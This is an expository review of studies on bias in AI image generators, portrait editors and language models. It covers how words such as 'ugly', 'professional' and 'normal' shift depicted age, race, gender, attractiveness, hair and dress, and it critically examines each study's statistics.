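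For each word, the researchers requested a person with that characteristic and a person with the opposite one. They then repeated the first request, adding "within the context of ugliness". They generated four pictures per prompt with each product, 624 in total. The four researchers classified the pictures themselves.

The pictures of people with the bad characteristics mostly showed white men. Only 14 of the 208 pictures for the first kind of prompt showed people of colour. When the phrase about ugliness was added, every cruel, intolerant or selfish person shown was white. Prompts with the opposite characteristics produced almost entirely young adults, with more women and a wider range of ethnicities.

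Kwon and colleagues suggest two causes. White men may be over-represented in the training data, and developers may have tried to avoid linking minorities with bad traits, which would leave white people to illustrate those traits. The second explanation fits the contrast between good and bad characteristics, but the researchers did not prompt the same products with just "a person". Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the bad words made the pictures whiter and how much the good words made them more varied.

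The evidence on age is more direct, because the researchers added ugliness to an otherwise similar prompt. Of the 16 people pictured for "arrogant", eleven were young adults and one was a senior. When the prompt also mentioned ugliness, only three were young adults and five were seniors. Sixteen pictures is a small sample, but most of the other words showed a similar shift towards older people.

The chatbots also generated explanations, including one from Grok that it had defined ugliness through "exaggerated aging and emotional distress". These explanations are poor evidence of how the pictures were made, because a separate model may have drawn them, a possibility mentioned in some of Gemini's and ChatGPT's answers. But they do show that old age counts as a sign of ugliness in the text as well as in the pictures.

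### Good character and good looks

People tend to assume that attractive strangers are intelligent, kind and good in other ways, which psychologists call the halo effect. Kwon and colleagues' pictures suggest a similar link in generators, where a good characteristic in the prompt leads to a younger and tidier person. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) measured this link in faces in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. They call favouring people for their looks "lookism".

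They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to make 26,400 faces of Asian, Black and White men and women. The prompts described people as attractive, intelligent, trustworthy, sociable or happy, or used the opposite word. A further set gave only race and gender. The researchers cropped each picture to the face and turned it into an embedding. They then calculated, for each group of people and each trait,

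L = (average distance to "unattractive" faces) − (average distance to "attractive" faces)

A positive L means that faces with that trait lie closer to the faces the same model draws as attractive, and a negative L means they lie closer to the unattractive ones.

In both models and for all the groups, people described with good traits looked more like "attractive" people, and those described with bad traits looked more like "unattractive" ones. An "intelligent" Black woman, for instance, looked more like an "attractive" Black woman than an "unattractive" one.

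Facial expression might explain some of this, because happy people and attractive people may both be smiling. Doh and colleagues therefore used embeddings from both CLIP and ArcFace, a model built to recognise individuals. ArcFace should respond less to a smile, and it showed the same pattern more weakly, so smiling probably doesn't explain the whole link.

Nearly all the differences were statistically significant, but the way they were tested makes significance easy to reach. Comparing 200 faces with 200 others gives 40,000 distances, which the tests treated as separate observations although each face appears in 200 of them. The consistency of the results across two models and two embeddings is better evidence than the very small p-values.

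Doh and colleagues also did not ask anyone whether the "attractive" faces were attractive. Alvero and colleagues later partly addressed this by running three automated attractiveness measures on the same faces. Faces from the "attractive" prompts scored clearly higher on all three, so the reference faces do at least differ in the expected direction by other standards.

Doh and colleagues judged by eye that Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly showed unhappiness through frowns and downturned mouths. In pictures from the newer version 3.5, unhappy people also looked older and less groomed, and unhappy women wore no make-up. A user who asks only for a sad woman in a story may therefore get one who also looks older and less groomed.

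The change in appearance can cause other software to misclassify gender. InsightFace and DeepFace classified only 12.3 and 9.7 percent of the "unhappy" women from version 3.5 as women, while a third program, FairFace, classified most of them correctly. Doh and colleagues treat the gender in the prompt as the correct answer, so some of the errors may come from the generator drawing masculine faces rather than from the programs. In either case, removing youth and make-up seems to make software less likely to classify a generated woman as female.

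### Beauty that nobody asked for

When the prompt gave only race and gender, with no evaluative word, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced faces closer to its "unattractive" faces than to its "attractive" ones. In version 3.5, the women's faces were closer to the "attractive" ones, but the men's were not when Doh and colleagues measured them with CLIP. A related calculation with ArcFace placed White and Black men closer to the "attractive" faces too, so the gap between men and women depends partly on the measure.

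Full-body images show a similar default. University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes* describes a study led by Delaney Thibodeau, a physical activity and health researcher at the University of Toronto. The team asked three image platforms for "a full-body portrait photo image of a female" and the same for a male. The 120 pictures included no women over 40, no bald men and nobody with a visible disability. More than 90 percent of the people had neat, shiny hair, clear skin and symmetrical faces. The word "female" applies to a woman of 60 as much as to one of 25, so images with no women over 40 represent it too narrowly.

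University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body* describes a larger set of 300 pictures from Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, which also included athletes. Women were more often young, blond and in revealing clothes such as swimwear, and men were more often shirtless and extremely muscular. When the prompt asked for an athlete without naming a sex, 90 percent of the pictures showed a man.

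*The 'Ideal' Body According to AI* reports on 48 pictures of athletes and non-athletes. High muscularity, which might be reasonable in a picture of an athlete, appeared in 91.7 percent of the athletes and 37.5 percent of the others. Low or very low body fat appeared in all the athletes and 95.6 percent of the others, so thinness was the default with or without the word "athlete".

### The gap between generated and photographed faces

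Alvero and colleagues made the most extensive test of this default. Their 51,300 faces came from 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, and they compared them with 89,435 photographs of real people. Three automated measures scored every face:

- SCUT learned from ratings that people in China gave to Asian and white faces.
- MEBeauty learned from ratings of a multi-ethnic set of faces.
- SwinFace learned from labels on photographs of celebrities, including the label "attractive".

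Across the generators, generated faces scored an average of 1.23 standard deviations higher than the photographs on SCUT, 0.94 higher on MEBeauty and 0.43 higher on SwinFace. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a gap of 1.23 would place the average generated face above nearly nine in ten photographs.

The researchers also scored about 15,000 profile photographs of professional fashion models. The fashion models scored higher on average, but 23 percent of the generated faces scored above the median fashion model. Among faces from prompts that asked for a woman, the share was 37 percent. By these measures, generated pictures of female doctors, cooks and shop assistants could therefore look rather like pictures of fashion models.

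The size of the gap depends heavily on which real photographs are used for comparison. The FairFace collection supplied nearly four-fifths of them. Measured with SCUT, the gap was 1.37 against FairFace and 1.98 against standardised portraits from the Chicago Face Database and its extensions. It was only 0.06 against the photographs used to train MEBeauty, which is too small to distinguish from zero. "More attractive than real people" therefore means more attractive than people as they appear in most research collections.

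In the human ratings, faces from each of the 23 generators scored higher than the photographs. The raters saw only an oval crop of each face, so hair, clothes and background could not affect their judgement. The difference also appeared when men attracted to women rated male faces and when women attracted to men rated female faces, so sexual interest does not explain it.

### Average faces

People tend to find a blend of many faces more attractive than most of the faces in it, which psychologists call the averageness effect. Blending smooths the skin, makes the face more symmetrical and removes unusual features, and people may like the result for reasons largely unrelated to culture. Image generators learn from huge numbers of faces, and guidance pulls their pictures towards a typical image for each prompt. They might therefore draw attractive people without having learned any particular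 ideal of beauty.

Alvero and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, but their data allow a rough check. They included StyleGAN2, an earlier generator that learned faces from a photograph collection called FFHQ and uses no written prompts. StyleGAN2 had no captions praising anyone's looks, so averaging could have produced its gain over FFHQ.

| Comparison | SCUT | MEBeauty |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 faces above FFHQ photographs | 0.45 | 0.39 |
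| Current generators above StyleGAN2 faces | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Current generators above FFHQ photographs | 1.25 | 0.87 |

If averaging produced all of StyleGAN2's gain and helped current generators equally, it would explain between a third and a half of their lead over FFHQ. This estimate is rough because the comparison used 211 StyleGAN2 faces, guidance may make current generators average more strongly, and the StyleGAN2 faces scored higher than current ones on SwinFace.

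If the generators were averaging faces, the results should resemble one another and receive similar scores. The scores of the generated faces varied more than those of the photographs, with a variance 1.53 times as large on SCUT and 2.79 times as large on MEBeauty. But these figures pool 27 generators and many prompts. Each generator could still draw much the same face every time for a given prompt, with the variation coming from differences between generators and between groups of people.

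People may like blended faces regardless of culture, but what a blended face looks like depends on which faces go into it. If most of the photographs a generator learned from show young people with light skin, the blended face will be young and light-skinned too.

### Newer models and the disagreement over them

Automated scores suggest that the problem is shrinking, but human raters saw no such improvement, according to figures from Alvero and colleagues. In the automated scores, Midjourney's average gap over photographs fell from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8, and three recent products from Google and xAI showed no gap or a negative one.

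| Generator | Automated gap (standard deviations) | Human gap (points on a 1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Grok Image | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| Nano Banana 2 | −0.01 | 0.62 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −0.52 | 0.37 |

The two columns use different units, so only the directions of change are comparable. For Midjourney, the automated gap fell by more than half while the human gap grew. The human gap fell between OpenAI's two releases, but the drop is small enough that it could be due to chance.

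The human ratings deserve more weight as evidence of what people find attractive. The automated measures were trained on photographs of real people and may miss whatever makes recent generated faces appealing. Their correlations with the human ratings were only 0.48 for SCUT, 0.51 for SwinFace and 0.61 for MEBeauty. The researchers had chosen SCUT in advance as their main measure and required a correlation of at least 0.50, which it narrowly missed.

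Preference training could have produced this disagreement, since the reward models that favour attractive faces were trained on people's choices, not on SCUT's photographs. The data can't show whether it did, because each release changed many things at once.

However, all 550 raters lived in the United States. This matters less for older generators, since their faces also scored well on SCUT, which reflects judgements by people in China. For the recent products that show no gap in automated scores, the claim that their faces are unusually attractive rests on these raters alone. They also rated only 20 to 59 faces for each generator in the table.

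### Which groups come out lowest

Alvero and colleagues used 14 racial, ethnic and national terms in their prompts, including "White", "East Asian", "Nigerian" and "German". Every generator's White faces scored higher than its Nigerian faces on both main automated measures, and all 54 of these differences remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. White faces also scored higher than Black faces in all 54 comparisons, and 46 of those differences remained significant after the correction.

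White faces scored highest on SCUT, but Korean faces scored highest on MEBeauty. Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces were the three lowest-scoring groups on all three measures, with Nigerian faces last. Faces with a national label often scored lower than those with a broader one. For example, Mexican faces scored below Hispanic or Latino faces, and Indian faces scored below South Asian ones.

The measures themselves may be biased towards white people. SCUT was trained only on Asian and white faces, so it may score other faces inaccurately. To test for this, Alvero and colleagues scored photographs of real people in the same way. The gap between white and Black faces was much smaller in the photographs, at 0.23 on SCUT's scale compared with 0.61 for generated faces, and 0.38 on MEBeauty's scale compared with 0.74.

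Comparing each group's generated faces with photographs of the same group cancels any fixed penalty that a measure applies to that group. In this comparison, generation raised White faces' scores more than Black faces' scores, by 0.73 standard deviations on SCUT, 0.69 on MEBeauty and 0.45 on SwinFace. This is also evidence against averageness as a full explanation, because blending alone should raise both groups' scores by similar amounts if the generator was trained on enough faces from each.

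One version of the objection still holds, because scores from an automated measure trained on few dark-skinned faces may rise less when such a face becomes more attractive. The comparison would then underestimate the gain for Black faces, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Human ratings could settle the question, but Alvero and colleagues base the ordering of groups on the automated measures and use the human ratings mainly to compare generated faces with photographs. People rated the generated faces higher than the photographs within each of six broad groups.

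Lighter skin alone does not explain the gap. After the researchers adjusted for skin lightness, apparent age, facial weight, blur and 38 other features such as hair and make-up, 77 percent of the gap between White and Black faces remained on SCUT and 99 percent on MEBeauty. The gap disappeared on SwinFace, but the same model produces both SwinFace's attractiveness score and the 38 features, so the adjustment may have removed the difference it was meant to isolate.

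These results do not necessarily conflict with Kwon and colleagues' finding that products illustrate ugliness with white men, because the two studies used different prompts. Kwon and colleagues named a bad characteristic and left the ethnicity open, while Alvero and colleagues named the ethnicity and left the person's looks open. A company could stop its product from drawing minorities for "ugly", and the product could still give a Nigerian pharmacist a less flattering face than a white one. An audit that tested only the word "ugly" would not detect that difference.

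### An experiment on hiring

Attractive generated faces could also affect how people judge real ones. Earlier experiments found that seeing very attractive people lowers the ratings given to the people seen next. Alvero and colleagues tested whether generated faces have this effect in hiring by asking 570 US adults to rate applicants for a customer service job.

All participants first rated the same four applicants, which showed how strict each participant was. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. Every group saw the same twelve profiles with ordinary photographs, mixed with eight profiles whose pictures differed by group. In those eight, one group saw photographs of real people, another saw retouched versions of the same photographs, and the third saw AI-generated faces. The written qualifications in each profile were the same for all groups.

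The important results concern the twelve shared applicants.

| Pictures on the other eight profiles | Shared applicants sent to interview | Average hireability (1–7) | Average trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 77.4% | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% | 5.26 | 5.23 |
| AI-generated faces | 72.5% | 5.07 | 5.00 |

Participants who had seen the generated faces sent about five fewer applicants in every hundred to interview, although the applicants were identical. The generated candidates scored slightly higher on hireability and trustworthiness than the real people they replaced, so participants were not simply marking down everyone in a pool with fake-looking pictures.

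The effects are modest, and the evidence for two of them is not strong. After correction, the p-values for interviews and hireability were both 0.037, in one-sided tests for a decrease. The planned statistical model for the interview decisions did not give a stable answer, so the researchers used another. The evidence for the effect on trustworthiness is stronger (p = 0.011). The effect did not grow significantly with each additional generated face, though it might be expected to if every attractive face raised the standard further.

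The researchers had also picked eight faces that earlier raters found especially attractive, with an average rating of 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real photographs. Even faces from GPT Image 1.5, the generator with the highest human ratings, averaged 5.16, and those from Nano Banana Pro averaged 3.47. Ordinary generated portraits on an employer's careers page would probably have a smaller effect, if any.

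The experiment also does not show that artificial faces are worse in this respect than attractive real ones. The retouching was mild and changed neither face shape nor eye size, so the retouched faces were not as attractive as the generated ones. The generated faces also differed from the photographs in ethnicity and polish. A fourth group, shown photographs of real people rated 5.75, would have separated the effect of beauty from the effect of AI.

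## What "professional" produces in portraits and in prose

"Professional" can mean that someone belongs to an occupation, is good at the job, or dresses and speaks as offices expect. An accountant who asks an image editor for a professional portrait already has the occupation and probably the competence. A photograph can't show that she passed her exams or that her figures add up, only her face, hair, clothes and surroundings. Apart from improving the quality of the photograph, the editor can only change how well her appearance fits what offices expect. It can therefore make her look like a convincing accountant while removing her braids or headscarf or changing her skin colour.

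### Rona Wang's profile picture

In July 2023 Rona Wang, a 24-year-old Asian student at MIT, uploaded a photo of herself in a university sweatshirt to the image editor Playground AI. According to NDTV, her instruction was "Give the girl from the original photo a professional LinkedIn profile photo." Wang has black hair and dark eyes. PetaPixel's *Asian MIT Student Asks AI for a Pro Headshot, Gets Turned White* (2023) reports that the result showed a white woman with blue eyes.

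One picture can't show which word was responsible. "LinkedIn" might have had the same effect without "professional", or the editor might have drawn a white woman whenever it had to redraw a face. University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces* quotes the researcher Amy Dawel, who noticed a similar change at the time and said that headshot tools were giving people of colour the skin and eye colour of white people. She was commenting in a news item about other research, not reporting a measurement.

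### Skin colour in newer editors

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in three recent editors with openly available weights. They chose 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Each editor applied each of 20 instructions to every portrait, which gave 5,040 pictures. Two AI models compared each result with the original.

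Skin became lighter in 62 to 71 percent of the pictures, depending on the editor. The share was 72 to 75 percent for Indian and Black people, 54 percent for East Asian people and 44 percent for white people. The AI judges also flagged a possible or clear change of race in 14 percent of the pictures of Indian people, compared with 1 percent of those of white people.

Half of the instructions were about work. One described a senior executive in "formal business attire", and another a housekeeper with a "practical and professional appearance", but none asked simply for a professional headshot. The other half had nothing to do with work and asked, for example, for a wheelchair user or for the same person thirty years older. The drift towards lighter skin appeared with both kinds of instruction, so these editors can lighten someone's skin without the word "professional". Seo and colleagues did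 not edit the same portraits with and without the word, so it is unclear whether it makes the drift worse.

The AI judges may also have exaggerated the drift. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin, they gave a sample of 500 pictures averages of 3.46 to 3.64, depending on the editor. Human raters gave the same pictures averages of 3.18 to 3.22, so they saw less than half as much lightening, though they still saw significant differences between racial groups. Some of the lightening could be brighter studio lighting, which would explain why it affected so many white people too. Lighting is less likely to explain an apparent change of race.

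Seo and colleagues also tried putting a description of the person's skin, eyes, nose, lips and hair before the instruction. For the editor FLUX.2-dev, they report that this lowered the score for race change by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for white people. The size of these reductions is doubtful, because they average 0.87 points across the seven groups. FLUX.2-dev's average score beforehand was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could have fallen by at most 0.62. Human raters also saw less drift with the descriptions, which supports the direction of the result. However, the descriptions made the editors somewhat less likely to carry out the requested edit. The researchers also point out that writing them means the most extra work for the people whose faces the editors change most.

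### Who looks competent

Competence is part of what "professional" means. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) generated 1,344 portraits with three products in March and April 2025. Of these, 576 came from prompts for "a person", "a warm person" or "a competent person", with 64 portraits per product and prompt. These prompts allow a comparison that portrait audits often lack. The table gives the share of portraits that showed women.

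| Generator | "person" | "warm person" | "competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48.4% | 45.3% | 28.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 42.2% |
| All three | 73.4% | 71.4% | 23.4% |

"Warm" made almost no difference, while "competent" reduced the share of women in every product. Weinmann and colleagues write that a man was 9.03 times more likely with "competent" in the prompt, but that figure is an odds ratio. Men's share rose from 27 to 77 percent, which is slightly less than threefold but still a very large change for one adjective.

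An auditor who tested Midjourney only on "a competent person" would find 42 percent women and might conclude that the product was nearly balanced, although the word "competent" had halved women's share.

The researchers had expected plain "person" to produce more men than women. They suggest the surplus of women may come from companies' efforts to correct earlier bias. If so, the correction largely failed when the prompt included praise for someone's ability.

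The other 768 portraits came from prompts for "a man" or "a woman". Women's faces filled less of the picture on average, and their heads tilted about two degrees more. Among the people who smiled, women smiled more broadly. Earlier research links all three features to lower status. But the products differed far more than the sexes did. Everyone smiled in DALL·E 3's pictures, while only two of Midjourney's 256 people did. If this carries over to headshots, whether a professional looks friendly or stern may depend mainly on the product.

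### Hair and clothes

Employers' dress codes can disadvantage people for hair or clothes that have nothing to do with their work. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Christy Zhou Koval and Ashleigh Shelby Rosette in which 480 people played recruiters and rated applicants based on their Facebook profiles. Across Koval and Rosette's studies, participants saw Black women with natural hair as less professional and less competent than Black women with straightened hair, and the women with natural hair were less likely to get an interview. *Research Suggests Bias Against Natural Hair Limits Job Opportunities for Black Women*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, lists afros, braids and twists among natural styles and reports that the bias was strongest in industries that expect a conservative appearance.

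Tests of whether AI models make the same judgement are much weaker. For *I Tested AI on Different Black Hairstyles. The Results Surprised Me*, an organizational psychologist writing as janicejnice had ChatGPT generate pictures of a Black woman and a white woman with four hairstyles each. She then showed the pictures to Claude and two image-recognition services. She reports that all three tools scored the Black woman highest for professionalism with straight hair. But Claude also rated the braids positively and chose a very short afro as the most intelligent look. It marked down the white woman's curly hair for being less structured.

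With only one picture per hairstyle, any other difference between the pictures could have affected the ratings. One of the services found no similarity between the Black woman's face with a big afro and with a short one. The author takes this as a failure of recognition, but the image generator may have changed the face along with the hair. Asking Claude "Which looks most professional?" also invites it to pick one picture even if the woman looks equally professional in all four.

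Summarising an August 2025 report of what appears to be the same test, Black Enterprise later wrote that the tools often rated braids as less "professional" or "intelligent". The author's own account reports only that the two recognition services attached no tags related to intelligence to the braids.

Clothing has been easier to study on a large scale. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, generated 500 faces and changed one feature at a time. Six open AI models then had to choose between pairs of words for each person, such as "competent" or "incompetent" and "wealthy" or "poor". The researchers calculated

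shift = (share of favourable answers after the change) − (share before it)

and averaged it over 25 pairs of words. The table gives the shift in percentage points.

| Clothing | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional or business | +8.5 | +12.6 | +16.3 |
| Smart casual | +8.2 | +12.6 | +17.3 |
| Casual | +2.1 | +5.4 | +9.7 |
| Streetwear | −6.7 | −2.2 | +1.7 |

The clothing pictures showed the whole body, while the originals showed only head and shoulders, so some of each shift may come from the framing. Comparing one kind of clothing with another avoids this problem. Business dress did much better than streetwear but no better than smart casual, so an image editor that always adds a suit applies a narrower standard of dress than the models that might judge the result.

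Messy hair lowered the ratings, but "messy" is itself an evaluative word, and the image editor determined what messy hair looked like. The 25 judgements did not include "professional", so the study shows which clothes these models rated favourably but not whether they would rate those clothes as professional.

A hairstyle can also affect which occupation a model assigns to someone. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) had models choose a job for a person in a photograph from a list that included engineer and criminal. It describes a stereotype that links certain hairstyles and Black people with the music industry.

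An image editor can also preserve a hairstyle only if it can draw it. AfroTech's *Spelman College Graduate Blanca Burch Launches Study That Exposes AI's Shortcomings* describes a project that used four AI products to generate more than 600 pictures of hairstyles. Burch counts a picture as accurate if 51 percent of respondents recognise the intended style and texture. She was still recruiting respondents in 2026.

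The nearest evidence on religious dress comes from tests by the Guardian. Young (2026), in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*, reports that ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab on request, and that Gemini did so when asked to make a woman look "more western". The tests don't show whether the word "professional" would be enough to make these products remove a hijab.

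### Professional prose

A text can show competence more directly than a portrait can, so a chatbot asked to make a text professional could improve its substance, its style or both. Suppose an employee in Pune writes to her manager: "Respected Sir, kindly grant me leave from Monday. I will do the needful before I go." A chatbot could make the request more competent by pointing out that she has forgotten to say when she will return. Or it could rewrite the message as "Hi Rahul, I'm taking leave from Monday and will wrap things up first." That version still lacks the return date, and it drops the honorific, the deferential request and an idiom common in Indian offices, so whether it is more professional depends on the office.

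*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports the best experiment on this kind of change. The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly gave some of them suggestions from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. A suggestion appeared in grey when the writer paused, and the writer could accept it with one key. Participants then had to type at least one character before seeing another, so they could not complete a text just by accepting suggestions.

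The suggestions made both groups faster, but the Americans gained more. The suggestions also made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans' in both style and content, and some participants described their own food and festivals as if to a Western outsider. All but one of the Indian participants reported speaking English, so the suggestions were probably not just correcting poor English.

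Nobody in this experiment asked for a professional tone, and only one of the four texts was for work. The model shifted writers towards one culture's style without any evaluative word in the request, much as image generators draw attractive faces that nobody requested. The experiment doesn't show how much further "make this professional" would move the same email. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that people who use built-in suggestions, unlike chatbot users, usually can't tell the model which style they prefer.

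Language models have also judged writers by their dialect. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English, then asked the models about the writers. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although the prompts did not mention race. Those models are now old, and they were asked to judge writers, not edit their work. But an applicant who suspects that an employer screens letters with a similar model has a practical reason to want standard English.

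### Why an applicant may want the code

The same argument applies to portraits, and it is the best defence of what these systems do. A job applicant has to deal with employers as they are. If recruiters penalise braids and streetwear, a tool that keeps both may lose her the interview, and she may not want to lose it for the sake of variety in generated pictures.

AI models that choose between candidates seem to favor the same things. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) repeatedly edited pictures of people, houses, hotels and products to make nine AI models more likely to choose them. For job candidates, the successful edits added formal business clothes and moved the person into a professional setting. A single round of editing raised the chance of selection by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points across the four tasks. In a separate experiment with 154 people,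 participants also preferred the edited pictures, but the published average combines all four tasks.

The quality of the picture may help too. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated AI-generated headshots higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people. Telling participants that AI had made a picture lowered its rating.

Kolli and colleagues' results strengthen the defence, because business clothes helped most where the models' initial ratings were poor. Without business clothes, the models rated elderly and obese people less favourably. Adding them raised favourable answers by 16.7 percentage points for obese people and 9.4 for thin people. A tool that refused on principle to add a suit would therefore withhold the most help from people whom these models already rate poorly.

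But the defence covers only changes that the applicant can reproduce. She can wear a suit to the interview or straighten her hair, though straightening takes time and money and she may reasonably decide not to do it, but she can't arrive with blue eyes. A picture like Wang's would be useless in a job application even if every recruiter preferred white applicants, because it shows someone else.

It also assumes that one code suits every application. Koval and Rosette found that the penalty for natural hair depended on the industry, so an editor that doesn't know which job the applicant wants may straighten her hair for an employer who doesn't care. It assumes, too, that the applicant chose the code. Typing "professional" is some evidence that she did, but prompt rewriting can add the word without her. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, it turned "a credit analyst" into "a professional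 credit analyst" in a black suit.

### If she asks only for better lighting

Suppose the same applicant uploads her photograph and asks only for better lighting. "Better" is also an evaluative word, but here it applies to the light. She has not asked to look more like other people's idea of an accountant, so employers' dress codes no longer justify adding a suit or straightening her hair.

If the editor wrongly leaves a woman's clothes unchanged, she can ask for a suit in one more sentence, but she may not notice that it has slightly narrowed her nose before she sends the picture out. One could argue that a helpful editor should anticipate what people need, since those who upload headshots are usually looking for work. It could do so by offering the suit as a separate version.

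Image-editing models often change more than users ask for. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, gave six models sequences of four instructions about hair, accessories and the direction of the head. They counted an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, or about one per sequence. In a typical case, a model changed the hair colour when the instruction mentioned only the hairstyle. Almost all the models made more unrequested changes to dark-skinned men and to older people, although the older group in one of the two photo collections consisted of only eight celebrities.

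The researchers did not test instructions about lighting, and their count covers features such as hair, beards, hats and glasses but not skin. Individual complaints suggest the problem extends to the face itself. *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo* (Smith, 2026) describes an AI editor that also altered the writer's face. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that AI editing removed signs of a woman's skin condition from a workplace photograph.

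With lighting, an unrequested change to the skin is especially hard to spot, because better light really does make skin look brighter. An auditor could separate the two by comparing the skin with something else in the picture, such as a white shirt. For matt surfaces, roughly,

brightness = share of light the surface reflects × light falling on it

Suppose her skin reflects 20 percent of the light and her shirt 80 percent. Under the same lamp, the shirt is four times as bright as the skin. Doubling the light doubles both, so the shirt is still four times as bright. If it is only three times as bright after the edit, the editor has either lightened her skin or put extra light on her face alone.

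Cameras complicate this because they compress bright areas, and a white shirt can reach the maximum brightness the picture can show. A grey wall or jacket would then be a better reference. The comparison also needs an instruction that keeps the same clothes and background, which many of Seo and colleagues' instructions did not. A request for better lighting does, so an audit using that request could measure how much of the lightening comes from the new lighting.

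## What "normal" produces

People seem to blend two meanings of "normal", "usual" and "approved", into one judgement. Bear and Knobe tested this in *Normality* (2017) by asking 92 people about 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television. One group guessed the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third gave the normal amount. Each person answered only one version, so they couldn't choose a normal amount to fit their other answers.

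The groups put the average at 4.00 hours of television a day, the ideal at 2.34 and the normal amount at 3.03. By these answers, the average person watches an abnormal amount of television. A simple ratio shows where the normal amount lies:

position = (average − normal) / (average − ideal)

The position is 0 if the normal amount equals the average and 1 if it equals the ideal.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal | Position |
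|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies told in a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 | 0.74 |
| Hours of exercise in a week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 | 0.72 |
| Hours of television in a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 | 0.58 |
| Percentage of middle school students bullied | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 | 0.01 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 | −0.05 |

The amount people considered normal fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, but its position varied a lot. The number of lies they considered normal was much closer to the ideal than to the average, while the rate of bullying they considered normal was almost exactly the rate they thought schools had. Bear and Knobe had picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. Only about 30 people answered each version, so the individual positions are rough.

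A further experiment ruled out the possibility that people simply misjudge averages. Participants saw 100 examples of an invented hunting tool for a second each, with a grade for how well each one worked. They then adjusted a picture to show either a normal tool or an average one. Participants shifted the length of the "normal" tool towards the best-graded length, but not the length of the "average" one.

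Ideals even affect words that look purely descriptive. When another group rated amounts of television from very small to very large, the neutral point was 3.83 hours, so the average of 4.00 counted as slightly large. This effect was much weaker than the one for "normal".

"Normal" is hard to audit because it mixes a statistical judgment with an evaluative one. Cowles and Knobe point out in *The Average Isn't Normal* that scientists compare things with the statistical average so routinely that the practice hardly seems to need explaining. But an auditor who compares generated pictures of "a normal family" with a census tests only whether the families are usual. Two people can agree on how many families in their country have one parent and still disagree about whether such a family is normal.

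### GPT-4 and the number three

In *Exploring Value Biases*, later retitled *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar pull towards the ideal in GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. They asked it for the average and ideal amounts of 40 things. They also told it to enter the first number that came to mind for each, so the test measured GPT-4's default answer rather than its response to the word "normal". They asked each question ten times and got consistent answers for 36 of the quantities.

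Their measure is

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

Here A is the average that GPT-4 gave, I is the ideal, and S is the first number. The sign is +1 if A is above I and −1 if it is below. A positive α means the first number lies on the ideal side of the average. Dividing α by the distance between the average and the ideal gives the same kind of position as in the table above.

α was positive for 24 of the 36 quantities. If both sides were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided would happen about 3 percent of the time.

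The individual answers make the result much less convincing. GPT-4's first number was 3.7 for the calories a person consumes in a day, 2.88 for the dollars a person cheats on taxes, and 3.35 for the percentage of students who cheat on an exam. Two-thirds of the answers were between 2.5 and 4, whatever the scale. GPT-4 also gave zero as the ideal for 19 quantities, including lies and parking tickets. When the ideal is zero and the average is well above 3, an answer near 3 counts as a shift towards the ideal even if it has nothing to do with the question. With the paper's averages and ideals, a program that always answered 3 would have scored 26 out of 36, two more than GPT-4.

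The paper's television example is also doubtful. GPT-4's average was 3.36 hours, its ideal 1.85 and its first number 3.25, so the first number was 0.07 of the way from the average to the ideal. The paper reports 0.92, which is roughly the remaining share of that distance. Across all the quantities, GPT-4's positions on this scale did not correlate with people's (−0.02).

A second experiment avoids the problem by using an invented hobby called "glubbing". The prompt listed 100 people's glubbing hours, which averaged about 45, with a grade for each. In one version, the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave more hours better grades. In another, fewer hours got better grades. The researchers then asked for the first number that came to mind, 100 times per version.

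GPT-4's answers averaged 46.7 hours when more was better and 36.5 when less was better. A habit of answering 3 would not explain this difference, because it would have produced the same number in both versions. When the researchers asked for the average, GPT-4 gave roughly the correct figure in both cases. They found no significant shift when the grades were missing or random.

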